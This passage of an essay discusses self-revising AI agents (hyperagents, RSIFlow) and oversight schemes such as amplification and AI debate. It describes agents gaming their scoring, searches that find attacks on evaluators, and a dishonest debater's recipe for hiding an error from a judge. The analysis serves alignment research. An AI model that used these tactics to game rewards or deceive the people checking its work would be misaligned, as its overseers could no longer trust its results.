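where n is the number of working copies it has already produced, and s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with its score. A candidate that scores as well as the average of the top three has s = 0.5, so if it has produced four copies, its weight is 0.1. A candidate that scores 0.1 lower has s ≈ 0.27. If it has produced no copies yet, the rule picks it almost three times as often as the better one.

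Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on four kinds of task. On programming problems, the hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved about as much (0.142 to 0.307), although its hand-written step was designed for programming. In the second task, agents read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the third, they designed the reward that a simulated four-legged robot would learn from. They practised with rewards for walking forward and were then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The researchers reserved the fourth task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, to test whether improvements carried over.

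They ran each version of the system five times for 100 rounds on the paper and robot tasks together. The table gives median scores on test problems the agents had not seen.

| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed at its starting version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive, each copy replaces its parent | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
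| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for predicting acceptance exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as the researchers acknowledge. In one case, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so always answering "accept" in the right format would probably score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from fixing the format. The robot scores are better evidence that revising the method helps, since the version with a fixed meta agent made progress there but ended well behind.

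The hand-customised version is a harder comparison. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. They nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the customised version often found rewards that only made it stand tall. Their main advantage seems to be that nobody had to rewrite the method for each new kind of task.

### Whether a better method carries over

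For the Olympiad grading task, Jenny Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs and kept their meta agents fixed. Each had 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The best graders reached a median score of 0.630, starting from zero. With the original meta agent, the median stayed at zero.

They then transferred the two halves of the program separately. With only the transferred meta agent, the five runs gained between 0.55 and 0.66. With only the transferred task agent, two runs gained nothing and the others gained 0.10, 0.19 and 0.56. So the improved way of making changes produced most of the benefit, and it worked on a kind of task it had not been used on before. Part of this gain, too, came from formatting the answers correctly.

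The improvements were fairly ordinary working habits. The meta agents had added code to record every version's scores, store notes on why changes had failed, and make bolder changes when many rounds remained. According to one note, version 55 predicted acceptance most accurately but was too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next step was to combine their strengths. Ought's relay players also made the most progress when someone had left them a clear next step.

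The head start seems to have shrunk with time. When the hyperagents continued revising themselves for 200 rounds, those that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that began with the simple agent reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't significant. A better method may have saved time without leading to a much better grader. The researchers also report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never changed.

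### What the researchers kept fixed

Hyperagents could edit their prompts, tools, memory and the order of their steps. They couldn't edit the language models, the tasks, the program that scored them, the number of rounds or the time limit per round. In the main experiments, they also couldn't edit the rule for picking parents. Jenny Zhang and colleagues say that every real system has some limit on what it can edit, and that theirs extends that limit.

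In a separate experiment, they also let the agents rewrite the rule for picking parents. This is the closest they came to testing self-revision on the question of what to try next, because the rule determines which version the system builds on. The agents started by picking parents at random, but in every run they soon arrived at rules much like the one in Monte Carlo tree search. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, random picking scored 0.428, the agents' own rules 0.491 and the researchers' rule 0.532. None of the differences was significant, but the results give no reason to think the agents found a better rule than the researchers did. The researchers suspect that the agents' rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

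### Fixed loops and fixed models

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed, human-designed loops limit self-improving agents. Such a loop may work in one field but fail in another, for instance because it relies on known correct answers. It may also stop working as the agent improves, because an agent can become better at producing solutions than at judging them. They therefore want agents to evaluate and change how they learn. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It tracks its own skills and chooses what to learn next, and it did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But Voyager always learns in the same way.

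*Hyperagents* supports the point about moving between fields, since the Darwin Gödel Machine failed outside programming until people customised it. It gives less support to the claim that fixed rules hold agents back within a field, because the researchers' rule for picking parents did at least as well as the agents' rules.

Liu and van der Schaar also consider whether reflection belongs to the agent if a person programmed it to reflect. They answer that it depends on who makes the decisions *during* learning. This is a sensible way to classify systems, but a person still made the original choice, just as a default is still the designers' choice when a worker follows it. They accept that an agent must be reasonably good at judging its own learning before it can improve that judgement, and that complete autonomy could trap it in unproductive loops. They favour sharing control between people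 and agents.

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting point can matter. A meta-agent tries to improve a small language model that writes code, uses tools and answers questions by searching. In each round, it diagnoses what limits the small model and picks one of three remedies: retraining the model, changing the prompts and procedures around it, or having it revise its answers. The meta-agent then records what it has learned and changes its own procedures accordingly, but its underlying model stays the same.

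Over five rounds, the average score of the smaller of two models the researchers tested rose from 37.5% to 51.2%. When they stopped the meta-agent from revising its own procedures, the score reached only 45.5%. So a meta-agent with a fixed method achieved 8 of the 13.7 points, and self-revision added the other 5.7. Later versions of the meta-agent weren't always better. When the researchers had five successive versions improve the same initial model, the last produced the best results on code and search but worse results on tool use than the three before it.

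The choice of underlying model made a larger difference. After five rounds, the small model solved 40 more of 164 programming problems when the meta-agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 more with Claude Sonnet 5, and eight more with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All three meta-agents could revise their own procedures, but they began with very different abilities. Huan Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make better use of feedback from earlier rounds.

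### Which versions of the objection survive

Self-revision answers the termination version of the regress objection. A hyperagent starts with a crude method, uses it, and changes it when a different one scores better. It doesn't need a separate agent to improve its meta agent, or another agent above that one. Unlike the towers of optimizers, it also doesn't need a person to set values at the top.

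The difficulty version of the objection still applies, because finding a better method also takes work. Jenny Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 100-round run on the paper and robot tasks uses about 84 million tokens, with 33 million used to edit the agents and the rest to test them. This can be worthwhile if the improved method is useful for many later tasks, but a worker with one hard problem may have no chance to make up for the effort.

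A system that revises its own way of choosing may not be able to tell whether a revision has helped. Suppose it tests 32 approaches in random order, at an hour each, then adopts a rule that would reduce the average search from 16.5 hours to 12. Search times under random testing have a standard deviation of about 9.2 hours, so one quick search with the new rule proves little. If times vary as much under the new rule, the system needs about 34 problems with each rule, or roughly 970 hours of searching, before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Those hours aren't wasted if the problems needed solving anyway, but the evidence would come too late to help with the first of them.

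A revision can also look like an improvement when it isn't one. On the domino puzzle, a system that earns points for every placement it rules out will favour revisions that help it list placements faster. If it earns points only for a complete proof, nearly every revision scores zero, so it can't tell which ones bring it closer to a proof. Habits learned on other puzzles might help, as they did with the Olympiad grading, but only if those puzzles reward looking for a new description of the problem.

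The warrant version of the objection still applies in a narrower form. A Gödel machine would have a proof that each change was worth making, but the proof would depend on the axioms and the measure of success that its designers had chosen. A hyperagent has only test scores to justify its changes, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues warn that it may learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Letting it revise the scoring as well would make this worse, because the easiest way to raise its score would be to award itself the maximum.

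Someone outside the system therefore has to supply a measure of success, and there may be no good measure for judging research. The hyperagents that predicted acceptance learned to match past conference decisions, so they would have scored just as well for reproducing the reviewers' mistakes.

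## Checking a result instead of choosing the approach

For some problems, a good measure of success is easy to supply. An overseer who can check whether a finished result is correct may not need to know how the workers decided what to try. The workers can follow a default, a hunch or a method they have revised repeatedly, and the overseer accepts any result that passes the check.

### Twenty-three divisions and one multiplication

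Someone can find the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The twenty-third division, by 83, is the first to leave no remainder, and it gives 97. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference in work between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product.

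A quicker way to factor 8,051 is to notice that it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). However someone finds the factors, they can be checked with the same multiplication. Similarly, a person who would never have thought of using colours in the domino puzzle can follow the proof in a minute.

The warrant version of the regress objection is therefore much weaker once somebody has a correct result. The difficulty version is unaffected, because somebody still had to do 23 divisions or notice the two squares.

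### Brute force and a careful evaluator

Christiano relied on this gap in another online discussion in 2018, with people who, like Dai, doubted that many short-lived workers could match a scientist's creative insight. He answered that the tree can replace the insight with a brute-force search, perhaps over the sort of proposals people would come up with, and put its effort into evaluating them. He said the evaluation can be a much larger process than the search.

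This looks circular, because evaluating a proposal may take insight too. The tree would then need another search, whose results would also need evaluating. Christiano thought that evaluation needs only easier searches, which avoids the loop and allows an argument by induction. Suppose evaluating the results of a search always takes only smaller searches, and people can evaluate the results of the smallest ones unaided. They can then use the smallest searches to evaluate the results of the next size up, and so on for any size.

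Prime numbers give an exact example of this shrinking. A standard test confirms that 83 is prime if we know the prime factors of 82, which are 2 and 41. (Dividing 2⁸² by 83 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 2⁴¹ or 2² by 83 doesn't.) We then have to confirm that 41 is prime, using the prime factors of 40, which are 2 and 5. To confirm 5, we need the prime factor of 4, which is 2. Each number we confirm is at most half the one before, so the chain has to end.

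Christiano's example is a search for theories that predict well, which might return a program that predicts well but also pursues a harmful aim. To detect this, the evaluator has to understand the program's reasoning. Christiano's impression is that, in this case, doing so requires only the kinds of search that the program itself runs, which is plausible because those searches have to fit inside the program. But he doesn't prove that this holds for evaluation in general. Judging whether a research direction is promising may take as much searching as following it, in which case the induction fails.

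### Cost, coverage and memory

One participant objected that brute force gives up on speed. Christiano replied that nobody runs the whole tree. Its size affects the number of training rounds, and the speed of training depends mostly on how fast the model can learn. This reply replaces a slow search with something hard to learn. Suppose each worker splits a list of 2⁴⁰ proposals, about 1.1 trillion, between two helpers, who do the same. The tree is 40 levels deep, so training would take about 40 rounds if distillation were perfect. But by the end, the model must be able to tell quickly whether half a trillion proposals include a good one. If the proposals are possible factors of a large number, a model that could do this would have learned to factor, which may be impossible in practice.

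The same participant pointed out that the evaluators need to look at different proposals and together cover the whole space. This is hard to arrange when a solution contains quantities that can vary continuously. Christiano answered that the tree can pick proposals at random. With 32 approaches, picking at random without keeping track of earlier picks takes 32 tests on average instead of 16.5, and the first 32 picks have a 36% chance of missing the one that works. In a continuous space, random picks work well only if good solutions fill a reasonable share of it.

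The last difficulty was memory. The simplex method, which finds the best solution to certain planning problems, is easy to hand over because a new worker can do the next step from a single table. In science, the participant feared, a worker might spend a week absorbing what others had found and have no time left to add anything. Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge across many workers. If reality satisfies two constraints according to a theory, one worker can be responsible for each. He argued that people can divide up anything they can formalise, such as calculus, but conceded that whether this works in general was an open question. Players in Ought's relay had this trouble with a long program, which gives the worry some support.

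The participant also complained that the scheme moves the safety problem elsewhere. If every worker faithfully carries out one step, the system's behaviour depends on whether tree search was the right method and on how well it scores results. Somebody has to choose that method, so checking results doesn't remove every choice about how to work.

### More search, more false approvals

A stronger search also makes the evaluator's job harder. Suppose the tree searches 2³⁰ proposals, about 1.07 billion, and only one is good. An evaluator that always approves the good one and wrongly approves one bad proposal in a million will approve about 1,070 bad ones. An approved proposal picked at random then has less than a 0.1% chance of being good.

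Christiano's larger evaluation process could help here. If a second evaluator has the same error rate as the first but errs independently, the expected number of bad proposals that pass both is about 0.001. But if both evaluators miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing, and a search that favours high scores tends to find proposals with such flaws. Christiano warned that the search might find an attack on the evaluator, and agreed that brute force only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating one.

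Some requirements are also much easier to test than others. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run it to see whether it solves them, but it is much harder to verify that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano proposes using a more capable overseer with some access to the reasoning of the system that wrote the program, though he considers this a hard problem in its own right.

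### Debate and the decomposition oracle

A long argument about economic policy has no simple check, unlike factoring. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Harth describes an idealised version. The first debater gives an answer and a list of statements that support it, including the statement that the others imply the answer. The second debater picks one statement to dispute. The first either supports that statement with a further list or ends the debate. When the debate ends, the judge tries to verify the disputed statement, and the first debater wins if the judge succeeds.

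The judge doesn't have to ask "what should I try next?", because the debaters choose how to split the argument and which part to examine. Harth summarises this as "Ideal Debate = HCH + Decomposition Oracle", where the oracle is an imaginary source of the best splits. He compares the first debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to demonstrate a known answer, and a worker in HCH to a student who still has to find the answer. His main objection to HCH was that workers get too little help choosing questions, so he was more hopeful about debate. He put the chance that debate wouldn't fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, but said this was inflated because practical problems might stop it first.

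His example is again the proof that T² + T + I can't be nilpotent, which he splits into seven claims. One rewrites λ² + λ + 1 as (λ + ½)² + ¾. If the second debater disputes it, the judge needs only school algebra to check it and doesn't have to know what "nilpotent" or even "vector" means. To check the claim that T stretches some vector by a real factor, the judge has to look up a theorem but doesn't have to understand why it is true. Only two of the seven claims require somebody to explain the specialised concepts.

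Harth also gives a better arrangement, with three claims at the top. The claims are that T stretches some nonzero vector v by a real factor, that T² + T + I multiplies v by some positive number α, and that T² + T + I therefore isn't nilpotent. The judge has to check the calculation of α only if the second debater disputes the claim about it, and can then ignore the rest of the proof.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have since measured how little a judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of s simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs, which takes

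log₂ s + 3

bits. For a computation with 2²⁰ steps, slightly over a million, that is 23 bits.

This greatly reduces the judge's work, but the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, and Harth's ideal version also assumes debaters of maximum ability. The oracle in his formula precisely names what HCH lacks, but naming it is no reason to think that developers can train a model to act as one.

### Errors that nobody can find

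Real debaters have limited time and computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither can find it. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, since quick tests can show this without finding them. One of the two claims must therefore be false, but a debater who could consistently tell which one could factor the number. Whichever claim the honest debater picks, the opponent can split it in the same way.

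Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is "A implies F", and otherwise it is "A". A similar trick splits each claim into two more. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false, so an opponent who picks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

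A judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. An expert may know an answer from experience and still have to build a long argument for a layperson, in which a single error would ruin the conclusion. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, less than half of the tree already contained around 30 claims. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

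They conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if a fairly random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A reply under their post explains that amplification has the same problem. A worker may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody can always tell whether a split will lead to a right or wrong answer without unpacking the whole tree. This makes the regress objection more serious, because a worker who asks "what should I ask?" may get bad advice and be unable to discover it from the answers.

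### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns points for correctly predicting the direction of his error, and more points for larger errors. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

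Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob is then wrong by only one percentage point. If she repeats this in the next round, he is wrong by about one part in 10,000. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose error nobody can find.

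The guarantee has two parts. Let d measure the depth of the debate and let ρ measure how sensitive each conclusion is to mistakes in its subclaims. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, needing not much more computation than she does, who limits her average payoff to

P / ρ^(d+1) + η,

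where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin. If she is right on 60% of the questions, she gets at most about 60% of what an honest Alice could get, so training her to earn more should also train her to answer correctly.

The first part requires Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. It also requires stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its q steps has ρ = q, because an error in any step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that future protocols might leave mathematical steps to a computer proof checker.

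If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. This makes the method less useful, but it doesn't let her win with false answers, because the second part of the guarantee holds whether or not the argument is stable. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has few parts. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions rather than to each one. The first version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

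### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to examine further or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has at least about a 26% chance of catching an error by checking one paper at random from her list, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. But if Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so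 the protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive.

Over d levels, Bob finds an error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least one debate in 1,024. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one covers each individual question, and each honest debater has a good strategy that doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

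Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without any information about how they reach them. If the best way to split a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, finding an error takes on the order of ρᵈ judgements. Better debate rules alone therefore can't make delicate arguments easy to check. In both protocols, Alice must also find a stable way to split the claim, and the theorems give no estimate of how long that takes her.

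### When there is no finished result

Passing a check shows that a result meets the standard, but not that an untried approach would have done worse. A correct 40-page proof passes the same check as a two-page proof that nobody looked for. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more for economic policy, where a plan can meet its employment target even though another plan would have created twice as many jobs.

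Checking also does little to help decide when to give up. If a worker has spent three weeks trying to prove a lemma by induction and still has no proof, an overseer can confirm that each step so far is correct, but those steps may never lead to a proof.

The overseer could ask two models to debate whether any untried approach is better. If Alice claims that none of 31 untried approaches is better, a single exception makes her claim false. If she splits the claim into one subclaim per approach, ρ is 31, and her argument has the same form as an argument that a number has no factor in any of 31 intervals. Bob may have to examine every approach to find the exception, which is the search the debate was supposed to avoid.

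Sometimes a single argument covers all the alternatives. The proof about colours shows that no placement of the dominoes can work, so a worker who sees it can stop listing placements, but somebody has to think of using colours first.
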